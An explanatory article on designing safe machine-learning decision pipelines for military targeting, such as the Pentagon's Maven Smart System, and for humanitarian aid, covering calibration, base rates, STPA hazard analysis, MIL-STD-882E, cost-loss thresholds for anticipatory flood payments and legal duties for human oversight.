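# Engineering safe and reliable decision pipelines that use machine learning, for military and humanitarian work

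## Decision pipelines and the place of machine learning in them

A decision pipeline is the chain from a sensor or database, through software and people, to an action and a record of it. Armed forces use decision pipelines to choose what to strike. Relief agencies and emergency managers use them to decide which district to warn, which streets to search first, or which families get money. Many of these pipelines now include machine-learning models, which are software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer.

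*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates computer support for such decisions to the 1970s, when designers relied on elaborate decision trees. Machine learning widened the range of inputs, because a model fitted to examples can sort photographs, video and free text, which handwritten rules handle badly. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that in 2022 one analyst would have needed 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort since 2017 to bring AI to its forces, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it.

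Most of this software is a decision aid that ranks, classifies, predicts or recommends, and formally leaves the decision to a person. One of the harder questions in this field is how much that person actually decides.

### The stages of a pipeline

A decision pipeline might help a county emergency office identify which buildings a hurricane has wrecked, or help a military headquarters list possible targets and the weapons that could reach them.

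| Stage | Building damage after a hurricane | Military target recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Satellites, aircraft and small drones photograph the coast; the office already holds building outlines and pictures from before the storm | Drones, satellites, radar and intercepts cover an area; databases hold older intelligence and lists of protected sites |
| Transmit | Crews upload images over whatever link survived, or drive the disks to the office | Relay links and classified networks bring the feeds to a headquarters |
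| Fuse | Software lines up the new pictures with the old ones and with the outlines | Software puts video, tracks and reports on one map and links those that concern the same object |
| Infer | A model gives each building a damage class and a score | A model draws a box around a vehicle or building and gives it a label and a score |
| Recommend | A rule turns the classes into a ranked list of streets or households | Software nominates targets and ranks the aircraft or weapons available |
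| Review | An analyst compares doubtful buildings with the pictures | Analysts check the detection; a commander, with legal advice, weighs the attack |
| Act | Search teams drive out, or an agency sends money | A crew strikes |
| Record | The office stores the image, model version, score, reviewer's choice and what the team found | The headquarters stores the same chain and an assessment of the damage |

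Real pipelines run in cycles. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review of reported uses, lists designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving among the steps of targeting, and notes that these steps usually occur in a cycle. The hurricane response is also a cycle, since what search teams find in the morning ought to change the afternoon's list.

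A user can now carry out the steps in the military column on one screen. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the main software platform to come out of Project Maven. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a target that a vision model has detected, compares nearby strike assets by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and then watches its effects through the sensor feeds. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports on a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, walked through the same sequence. He said that the job used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Those transfers were slow, but each one put the detection in front of a person, so a designer who automates them has to ask whether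 anybody was catching mistakes there.

Machine learning is used mainly in the fuse, infer and recommend stages. There is rarely just one model, and one model's output is often another's input. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, in which vision models track objects in images, language models search text for intelligence on hostile actors, and other models handle the remaining streams. According to Palantir, handwritten rules can then alert an operator when the combined data meet some condition. A former technology chief of the Maven programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models in Maven can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time.

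### Models, scores and two kinds of error

A model here is a fitted function. Engineers collect examples with known answers, such as pairs of before-and-after pictures graded by experts, and adjust the function until its answers match the experts'. It can then grade new pictures. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a systems engineer's paper on defence applications, Johnson (2021) explains that a trained model therefore depends on the quality, quantity and representativeness of its training data, and that military data of the right kind are scarce, often classified and expensive to gather.

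The model usually gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 along with the grade, but this score may not be a reliable probability. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose it gives 200 buildings a score of 0.8 for "destroyed". If the score is calibrated, ground teams should find about 160 of the buildings destroyed. If they find 120, the score should have been 0.6, and anyone who used the scores to plan shelter space planned for too many homeless families. The model may still rank the buildings correctly, which is all that a search team needs, so whether poor calibration matters depends on how the next stage uses the score.

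A false alarm is an action or warning without cause, and a miss is a failure to act or warn when there was cause. Headline accuracy hides both. Take 10,000 buildings of which the storm destroyed 500, and a model that finds 90 percent of the destroyed ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

- it flags 450 destroyed buildings and misses 50;
- it also flags 475 buildings that are standing (5 percent of 9,500);
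- it gets 9,475 of 10,000 right, or about 95 percent.

Of the model's 925 flags, 475 are false alarms, so slightly more than half are wrong. In a town where the storm destroyed 4,000 of 10,000 buildings, the same model produces 3,600 correct flags and 300 false ones, so less than 8 percent are wrong. A user who learned to trust the flags in the second town will be badly misled in the first.

That comparison favored the model by holding its error rates fixed. In practice they often change too, because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A damage model trained on shingle roofs in clear weather may do much worse on metal roofs photographed through haze, or in a town where blue tarpaulins from last year's storm still cover the holes. The output looks the same, with the same kind of score attached, so the drop in accuracy shows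 up only when someone checks the output against the actual damage on the ground.

### Time, links and who can stop an action

Latency is the time between an event and the pipeline's response to it, or the time that one stage takes. If a satellite passes over at 09:00 and search teams get their list at 15:00, the latency of the chain is six hours. Cutting the model's running time from eight minutes to four would shorten that by at most four minutes.

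The delay often comes from bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. A 4-gigabyte image takes 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours, to send over a link of 2 megabits per second. A list of 10,000 damaged buildings at 100 bytes each is 1 megabyte and takes four seconds. A team that can run the model beside the aircraft therefore sends the list at once, but the reviewer who receives it has no images to check the damage grades against.

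A person can control a system's actions in two ways. Under prior approval (often called human in the loop), a person must approve each action before it happens. Under supervision with veto (human on the loop), the system acts unless a person stops it in time. For example, a flood-warning system that texts people in a valley could send each message only when the duty officer presses a button, or send it after ten minutes unless the officer cancels it. The two arrangements look similar while the officer is at the desk. But if the officer is asleep or the link is down, no messages go out under prior approval, while all of them do under supervision with veto. The choice therefore depends on whether a false alarm or a missed warning does more harm.

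### How correct parts add up to a harmful whole

An agency can test every component, find each one correct, and still hurt people, because harm can arise when one component's output becomes the next one's input.

A pipeline can fail when a word changes meaning between components, even if each component works as specified. Suppose a damage model grades buildings by what is visible from above and makes no errors. A payment rule then pays every household in a building graded "major damage" or "destroyed". If a storm surge pushes a metre and a half of water through 400 houses whose roofs hold, the model correctly grades them as showing no visible damage, and the families get nothing although their homes are ruined. No test of the model or the rule alone would find the fault, which is that the rule uses a grade of visible damage as a measure of all damage.

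A pipeline can also count the same evidence more than once where its stages join. Suppose a rescue centre puts the odds that people are trapped in a certain building at 1 to 10, about 9 percent, and that a credible report raises such odds fourfold. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, to 6.4 to 1, or roughly 86 percent. But if all three repeat a single social media post, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the odds should be 0.4 to 1, or about 29 percent. Even if each report is an accurate copy and the arithmetic is correct, a team can go to the wrong building because the fusion stage did not pass on where the reports came from.

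Information can also become wrong as it ages. A convoy using a map that was correct in the morning may be sent to a bridge that closed at noon. A target file that described a building correctly when it was written can be wrong by the day of the attack. The strike at Minab, in Iran, brought this danger to public attention.

Ordinary software also has these faults, such as mismatched units and stale caches, but learned components make them harder to find. Johnson points out that systems engineering developed around machines that give a predictable output for a given input, whereas AI systems can fail suddenly, in unexpected ways and for reasons that are hard to trace. She concludes that validation may have to continue while the system is in operation. For a pipeline, that means monitoring the connections between components as well as the models.

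### Decision aids and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. This definition does not require AI, and some classifications include landmines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes two differences between such weapons and decision aids. First, autonomous weapons work only in the attack phase of targeting, while decision aids can be used in every phase, from choosing targets to assessing damage. Second, an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake in a decision aid harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it.

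The distinction is clear in principle, and defenders of systems like Maven rely on it. One former senior defence official, who also criticised the Pentagon's secrecy about Maven, told DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's video had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war with Iran.

Changing a setting can move a system from one category to the other without any change to its software. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence missile system, which uses the same sensors and missile in both of its modes. In manual mode, an operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, whereas in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it on its own.

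Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, can do so without any change of setting. If a reviewer approves every recommendation, the review adds a delay and a signature but stops none of the model's false alarms. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver". Nadibaidze and colleagues do not assume that decision "support" systems support people, because in many instances they appear to diminish the human role. At machine speed, when outputs arrive faster than a person can examine each one, the habit is almost unavoidable.

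CSIS takes the more favourable view that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour. It may be right, but the measurements it offers cover speed and staffing. In the best-known example, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The comparison doesn't include error rates, so it cannot show whether the smaller team examined everything the larger one did.

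Some outputs may now reach a commander without review. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven would begin transmitting "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. He was describing a plan for intelligence, not strikes. If it went ahead, the person who acts on such a product is also the first who can question it.

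### How widely armed forces use such systems

Maven is the military system with the most public figures, nearly all of them from officials and from the company that sells it.

*Data inputs.* US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by Manson that CSIS cites. Unnamed industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Tom's Hardware reports that Palantir claims more than 150 sources in its own demonstrations, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Defence officials also say that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

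James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said on 22 September 2026 that the number of people using Maven had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The January figure fits earlier numbers, since 20,000 users in May 2025, doubling every six months as Palantir claims, would have reached about 50,000 by then. Mazol did not say how often those people use it. The Marine Corps has published a figure closer to a measure of activity, about 5,500 Marines in the month before an August training summit. Its licence has covered every command, including the reserves, since 1 October 2026. Instructors are struggling to keep pace. The man who leads the Maven training plan at one U.S. Army centre said the system "is being fielded so fast" that they must deliver training as quickly as possible.

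Many of Maven's new users do not work on targeting. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the Pentagon has found uses for it in logistics, force readiness and budgeting.

The usual figure for Maven's output is 1,000 recommendations per hour. It comes from remarks Whitworth made at a Palantir conference in March 2026, which Tom's Hardware reported secondhand from The Register. He was describing how many Maven can generate, so the figure is a capacity. At that rate a recommendation arrives every 3.6 seconds, and 20 people who did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each. Actual strikes have been far slower. According to CSIS, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about 42 an hour. Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days works out to about 14 an hour. These figures don't show how many recommendations people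 rejected or how many were wrong.

On 9 March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. His memo let officials adjust the timelines if a task would hurt delivery to the forces. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the move as something Feinberg had directed, and no official confirmation that it happened has turned up since. The planned funding suggests that Maven will be permanent, since CSIS finds $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in the 2027 budget request.

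Earlier uses of the label "program of record" cause confusion. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* reports that "NGA Maven" had that status from 7 November 2023, but this covered only the geospatial agency's share of the work. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps*, about a licence from August 2025, already calls the Smart System a "Joint Program of Record", perhaps because of that earlier designation.

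Other armed forces also use decision aids. Nadibaidze and colleagues review reported cases from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and caution that outsiders can rarely determine which technologies a system contains or what part it played in a given attack.

### How widely relief agencies use them

Humanitarian work has no single platform whose licences can be counted, so the evidence of use comes from individual projects. Damage assessment has had a common training set since 2019, when Gupta and colleagues released xBD. It contains about 850,000 building outlines on satellite images from before and after disasters, and uses a four-level damage scale. The World Food Programme and Google built SKAI, an open-source damage-assessment tool, and emergency teams ran models on drone imagery after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024.

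The best-documented case is a cash-aid scheme in Togo. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government and the charity GiveDirectly used satellite images and mobile-phone records to pick out poor households for payments. Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that the scheme wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer eligible people than the geographic methods the government was considering. It would have left out 9 to 35 percent more than selection based on a full social registry, which Togo did not have. These results are more informative than any public figure on Maven because they compare the scheme's errors with those of specific alternatives.

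These cases show that agencies have used such models in live operations, but not how common the practice is in late 2026. They also provide no evidence that humanitarian use is on the scale of Mazol's 100,000 users.

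## Deciding what to automate: hazards, thresholds and safety requirements

Researchers could evaluate the Togo cash scheme because it made one specific decision, which households to pay, and the government had specific alternatives to compare it with. A project that starts with a promising model and then looks for a use has neither a specific decision nor specific alternatives. It is safer to state the decision and who is responsible for it, write down the conditions in which the system may run, search for hazards, turn the hazards into testable requirements, and only then decide how much to automate, if anything.

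An invented example illustrates most of these steps. A disaster agency wants to send $50 to each of 2,000 households in a river district shortly before a flood, so they can move their animals and buy food while the market is still open. Software will read a river forecast every morning and either release the money or recommend that an officer release it.

### The decision, its owner and the operating conditions

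The decision, made each morning from June to September, is whether to pay the 2,000 households now, at a cost of $100,000, so that the money arrives a day before the flood. Stating it this way is better than "predict floods", which leaves out the action, its deadline and its cost.

The decision also needs an owner, a named post whose holder sets the threshold, accepts the remaining risk and can switch the system off. A working group is unsuitable because it can't respond immediately at any hour. Armed forces also have a legal reason to name an individual. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which combines a study commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel with the International Committee of the Red Cross's own observations, the ICRC holds that responsibility for an attack rests with individuals and their commanders, who cannot transfer it to a program.

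Operating conditions are the written list of circumstances in which the system has been shown to work and may be used. For the flood system the list might read:

- the month is June, July, August or September, and the district is the one in the tests;
- the river gauge has reported within the last three hours;
- the forecast comes from the model version that the agency tested;
- the predicted flow lies within the range of past floods in the test record;
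- mobile-money agents in the district are open and hold cash.

A person or a program can check each of these while the system runs. Nobody can check "normal conditions".

The list matters more for learned models than for ordinary software because of distribution shift. The kind of prediction also matters. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) separates predictions that rest on well-understood physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions about what people will do, which deserve much more suspicion. It cites research finding that few tactical or operational models of the second kind had ever been adequately validated. The flood system contains both kinds, a physical forecast of the river's height and a behavioural forecast that families will use the money to leave. The agency would be wise to automate only on the basis of the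 river forecast.

Language models make the list harder to write. Probasco and colleagues accept their use in decision aids in principle, but object to products that look like an all-purpose "battle buddy", which identifies units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to a drone. Without clear limits, users will use such a product for tasks that nobody has tested. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where several of these researchers work, recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their forces may use a decision aid.

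The Pentagon decided in January 2026 to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A supplier's restrictions therefore cannot replace operating conditions, and the armed forces may have little choice but to write those conditions themselves.

Some projects appear to skip this work. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review in which the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The review covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and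 some of the ten were at an early stage, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### Finding hazards with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control, not only of components. This suits decision pipelines, where components that each work correctly can still cause harm together. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps for the analysis.

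1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough circumstances, ends in a loss. For flood aid the losses are deaths, hunger and ruined livelihoods. One hazard is that families in the flood's path have no money when they need to move, and another is that the fund is empty when a flood comes.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can command whom and what information comes back. The officer can approve, cancel or change the threshold. The software can tell the payment company to release or stop. Gauge readings, forecasts, payment receipts and calls from the district come back.
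3. Take each command and work out when it would be unsafe. The method prompts the analyst with four possibilities: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it does harm, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. Trace how each unsafe command could come about, including through missing feedback, a wrong picture of the situation, or a command that never reaches its destination.

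Here is the result for a single command, "release the money".

| Unsafe control action | One way it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given: a severe flood is coming and the software does not release | The gauge fails at midnight and the software keeps using the last, low reading | If no reading arrives for three hours, the software alerts the officer within five minutes and marks the forecast as invalid |
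| Given wrongly: the software releases and no flood follows | The model learned from records that predate a new embankment | In a replay of the past 20 years, with today's embankments, at least half of all releases precede a flood |
| Too late: families queue at cash points on the flood plain as the water rises | The forecast arrives on Saturday and the officer reads it on Monday | In 19 of 20 unannounced drills, weekends included, money reaches accounts within 36 hours of the forecast |
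| Too early: families spend the money on ordinary needs before the danger is clear | The software acts on a ten-day forecast | The software releases only on forecasts of five days or less |
| Stopped too soon: half the village gets nothing | The next forecast is slightly lower and the software halts the batch | Once a batch starts, only the officer can halt it |
| Continued too long: some families get paid twice and the fund runs short | The payment link times out and the software tries again | The payment company accepts each household number once per flood |

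Only the embankment row describes a model that has learned the wrong thing, so a team that tested just the model's accuracy would miss the problems in the other five rows.

A requirement is testable if two people who watch the same test would agree on whether the system passed, but the test can still be weak. For example, twenty years of records may contain only four severe floods, and a system with a 50 percent chance of catching each one would catch all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The owner should know this before treating a perfect score as proof.

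STPA also depends on the diagram from the second step being complete. If the analysts forget that district officials can phone the payment company directly, they will not examine that command. The method gives no probabilities, so it does not show which hazards in a long list deserve the most work.

### Setting the amount of work with MIL-STD-882E

For this, the US armed forces use a system-safety standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*. Its latest edition appears to be Change 1 of 27 September 2023, which GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists as active and most current. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, a local supplement dated 1 May 2026, still refers to 882E. Slides from 2024 hosted by NDIA, a US defence-industry association, list 62 gaps in the standard and outline plans for an 882F and then an 882G. Anyone drafting a contract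 should therefore check which edition is current. They should also name the tasks required, because if a contract cites the standard without naming any, only Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*.

For hardware, the standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, it replaces probability with the software's degree of control, because past failures are a poor guide to how often a new program will go wrong. The analyst first rates the severity of the worst credible result as negligible, marginal, critical or catastrophic, then assigns the software to one of five categories of control. Any death counts as catastrophic. A matrix combines the two ratings into an index from 1 to 5, which determines the work required. The flood system belongs in the catastrophic column because a late payment can leave a family in the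 path of a flood.

| Category of control | Flood-aid example | Index | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The software pays and nobody can stop it in time | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | The software pays unless the officer or an independent check stops it in time | 1 | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | The officer must complete the payment, and independent checks cover each hazard | 2 | The same without the code analysis |
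| Influential | The forecast is one of several things the officer consults | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | The software only files receipts | 5 | None for safety |

The first two rows have the same index, so where people could die, supervision with veto does not reduce the work that the software needs. A supplier who cites the veto as a reason for lighter testing is misreading the standard.

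Automation bias can lead officers to defer to a decision aid that is described as merely influential. Nearly every aid can be described that way, which makes the lower rows tempting, so an agency that wants the index of 3 should be able to show cases in which officers decided against the forecast for good reasons.

The code analysis also suits learned models badly, because reading a neural network's code reveals little about what the network will do. A team that takes the top row seriously would have to examine the data as carefully as it would examine code under the standard.

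### What the Naval Postgraduate School studies found

A set of studies at the US Naval Postgraduate School in 2021 tried this kind of analysis on decision aids for air and missile defence. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) splits an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the result, and looks for failures in each. It then works through three scenarios. In a ballistic-missile attack, the crew does not trust a decision aid. On a ship defending itself, faulty training data lead to either a missed attack or an attack on something harmless. In the defence of an area, strategic and theatre-level systems have different biases and may recommend different actions.

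The first scenario shows that a crew that has learned to ignore its software can lose the ship as surely as one that follows it too readily, which is the usual worry about automation bias. A requirement about trust therefore needs both a minimum and a maximum.

To rank the failures they identified, Cruz and colleagues used a risk framework that the US standards institute NIST designed for the security and privacy of information systems. They assigned remedies to project phases, from concept to operation. They built the scenarios partly from their own experience in missile defence and the Marine Corps, so their rankings are informed judgement about systems that mostly did not exist yet and should not be read as failure rates.

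*Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), the project's summary, sorts the remedies into inherently safe designs, safety reserves, mechanisms that let the system fail safely, and procedures for operators. In the flood system, an inherently safe design lets the software pay only registered households, so no error can send money elsewhere. A safety reserve keeps enough in the fund for a second flood. To fail safely, the system needs a fallback state, a simpler mode it enters when a check fails. A procedure might have the officer call the district before paying. The order matters because MIL-STD-882E ranks removing a hazard by design above warning people about it, and warnings above training.

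### Base rates and the cost-loss rule

The table includes a requirement that half of all releases precede a flood, which needs to be justified. The right proportion depends on how rare floods are and on the consequences of each kind of error.

Suppose the software makes 10,000 weekly checks across many districts and years, and a flood follows in 1 percent of them. It raises the alarm before 95 percent of floods (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95 percent of the weeks without one (its specificity). Then:

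- of the 100 checks that precede a flood, it raises the alarm in 95;
- of the 9,900 others, it raises the alarm in 495;
- of its 590 alarms, 95 are true, or about 16 percent.

The cost-loss rule tells the agency whether 16 percent is enough. Let *C* be the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would avoid if the flood comes. Acting costs *C* every time and saves *L* with probability *p*, so on average it pays when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which is to say when

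*p* > *C* / *L*.

Paying 2,000 households costs $100,000. If the payment spares each household $250 in lost animals, spoiled food and expensive loans, the avoidable loss is $500,000 and the threshold is 100,000 / 500,000 = 0.2. An alarm that is true 16 percent of the time is below the threshold, because each round of payments would save about $80,500 on average and cost $100,000.

The agency can improve the odds in several ways.

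| Change | Share of alarms that are true | Price of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | |
| Raise specificity from 95% to 97% | 24% | A better model, if one exists |
| Run only in a ten-week monsoon season that contains all the floods | about 50% | Any flood outside the season goes unwarned |
| Require a second, independent alarm of equal quality | 78% | The pair catches only 90% of floods |

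Restricting the model to the monsoon season, as in the monsoon row, requires almost no extra resources. About 5 percent of weeks in that season precede a flood, and the same model's flood warnings are three times as likely to be correct when it isn't used in the dry months. The result in the last row is less dependable than it looks, because two forecasts that use the same rainfall estimate will often be wrong together.

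*L* has to be the avoidable loss. If the flood destroys $2 million of property and the payment can prevent only a quarter of that, an agency that divides by the whole $2 million gets a threshold of 0.05 and pays out far too often.

The forecast probability also has to be calibrated. When the forecast gives a 25 percent chance of flooding, the agency expects to gain $25,000 by paying. If floods follow such forecasts only 15 percent of the time, paying loses the agency $25,000 on average.

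Poor families benefit from $50 even in a dry week, so a payment made on a false alarm may not be entirely wasted. If the agency values that benefit at $40,000, the threshold becomes (100,000 − 40,000) / (500,000 − 40,000), or about 0.13, and the original alarm is good enough after all. This argument doesn't apply to evacuations, which cost people wages and make them less willing to leave next time. The rule also doesn't determine how to weigh a death against money. The owner of the decision has to do that, and should do it before the season starts.

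### A forecast trigger in use

The United Nations used a trigger of this kind, with two stages, on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in 2020. Agencies would get ready when the Global Flood Awareness System, a European forecasting service, forecast a more than 50 percent chance, up to ten days ahead, that the flow at the Bahadurabad gauge would stay above the one-in-five-year flood level for three days. They would hand out aid when Bangladesh's own flood centre forecast, up to five days ahead, that the river would rise 0.85 metres above the official danger level.

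The forecasts met the first condition on 4 July and the second on 11 July. The UN's emergency fund released about $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, about $53, to some 23,000 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill, Dercon and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey taken afterwards, in which recipients were 36 percent less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood than similar households that got nothing. The researchers did not assign the payments at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

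That is good evidence that the money helped, but one success gives almost no information about how often the trigger raises false alarms. A trigger set for one-in-five-year floods should fire about twice a decade. That is too seldom to measure its error rate in live use, so the designers have to test it on old forecasts.

Under the cost-loss rule, a threshold of 50 percent suits an action that costs half of what it saves. It would be too cautious for the invented district above, because the agency would not act at 30 percent, even though spending $100,000 would then save $150,000 on average. The UN's figure is the probability of a high flow at one gauge, not the probability that a given family's house floods. Someone has to connect the two with flood maps, and errors in that step will not show up in any score of the river forecast.

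Both of those forecasts relied on conventional river models. A learned model might give more warning. *Global Prediction of Extreme Floods in Ungauged Watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) reported that Google's five-day forecasts of extreme floods were about as reliable as the European service's same-day estimates, or better. An agency that switched models would have to set its threshold again, because the same probability from each model may not indicate the same chance of flooding.

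### Turning legal duties into requirements

A flood agency can mostly choose its own thresholds, but armed forces have legal duties that apply regardless of any threshold calculation, and those duties are not written as engineering requirements. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Lawyers and commanders must judge what is "feasible", and an engineer can only make sure that the pipeline leaves them able to comply.

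US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from them before continuing.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update to that text within 90 days and a review every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The deadline was 3 September, but the revision was still under way later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of Washington Post reporting. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a US senator, worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing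 or reduce the role of operators' judgement, and asked what would offset the risk. A programme should note beside each requirement which version of the directive it comes from, so that the affected requirements are easy to find when the new text is published.

The directive only partly covers decision aids. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes how the directive classifies weapon systems, and autonomous weapons get the strictest review. Software that recommends a target and waits for approval is outside that class, even if its user approves every recommendation. CSIS proposes closing this gap by treating the whole software chain as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse the existing categories. CSIS's proposal would make more difference for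 a system like Maven, because tighter definitions would still leave software that only recommends targets under lighter review.

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 contains more concrete rules:

- Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and companies from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, with waivers case by case, according to Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).
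- Section 1061 deals with notifying Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records.
- Section 6602 has the heads of intelligence agencies track how well their AI performs, including its safety and lawfulness, and Section 6603 calls for testing standards for widely available models, as Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* explains.

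The act also provides for a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, which the Institute for Law & AI counts among its notable provisions.

An engineer might translate some of these duties as follows.

| Duty | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Each recommendation shows the evidence behind it and the date of the last observation; records older than the commander's limit go back for a fresh check | Testers plant outdated records in an exercise and count how many get through |
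| Take feasible precautions | The reviewer sees at least one source that the model did not use, and the list of protected sites | Testers make the second source contradict the model and see whether reviewers notice |
| Suspend the attack when doubt arises | An order to stop arrives within a set time over the worst link in the operating conditions | Timed drills on a degraded link |
| Allow human judgement | Recommendations arrive no faster than the rate at which reviewers in trials caught planted errors | Trials at rising speeds |
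| Exclude banned AI (Section 1532) | The programme keeps a list of every model, including those inside suppliers' products, with its developer and country | An auditor traces a sample back to its origin |

The first row guards against outdated target files. The fourth sets a numerical requirement for human oversight, because the phrases used in policy don't include one. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United Kingdom works to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states advocate "meaningful human control". Until a programme adds a time limit and an error rate, its developers could claim that a system that gives its reviewer two seconds satisfies any of these phrases.

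Passing every test in the table would not make an attack lawful. The ICRC insists that technical indicators can never replace the human judgement the law requires, for example on whether civilian harm would be excessive. The tests show only that the pipeline gave someone a fair chance to make that judgement.

### Whether to automate at all

The ICRC recommends that users be able to understand and challenge an output, check it against another source, and have enough time to deliberate. In its view, relying on a single output to decide that a target is lawful is unlikely to meet the duty to assess all available information. It is more cautious about software that recommends actions or makes predictions than about software that describes what is there. It also notes that US Army guidance treats "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

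The military argument for wider use of automation is that people can be too slow. Johnson and colleagues claim that warfare often moves faster than people can decide, and conclude that the level of automation should change with the situation. Operators would weigh the options when there is time, and the system would become more automatic when there is very little. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made the broader argument when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

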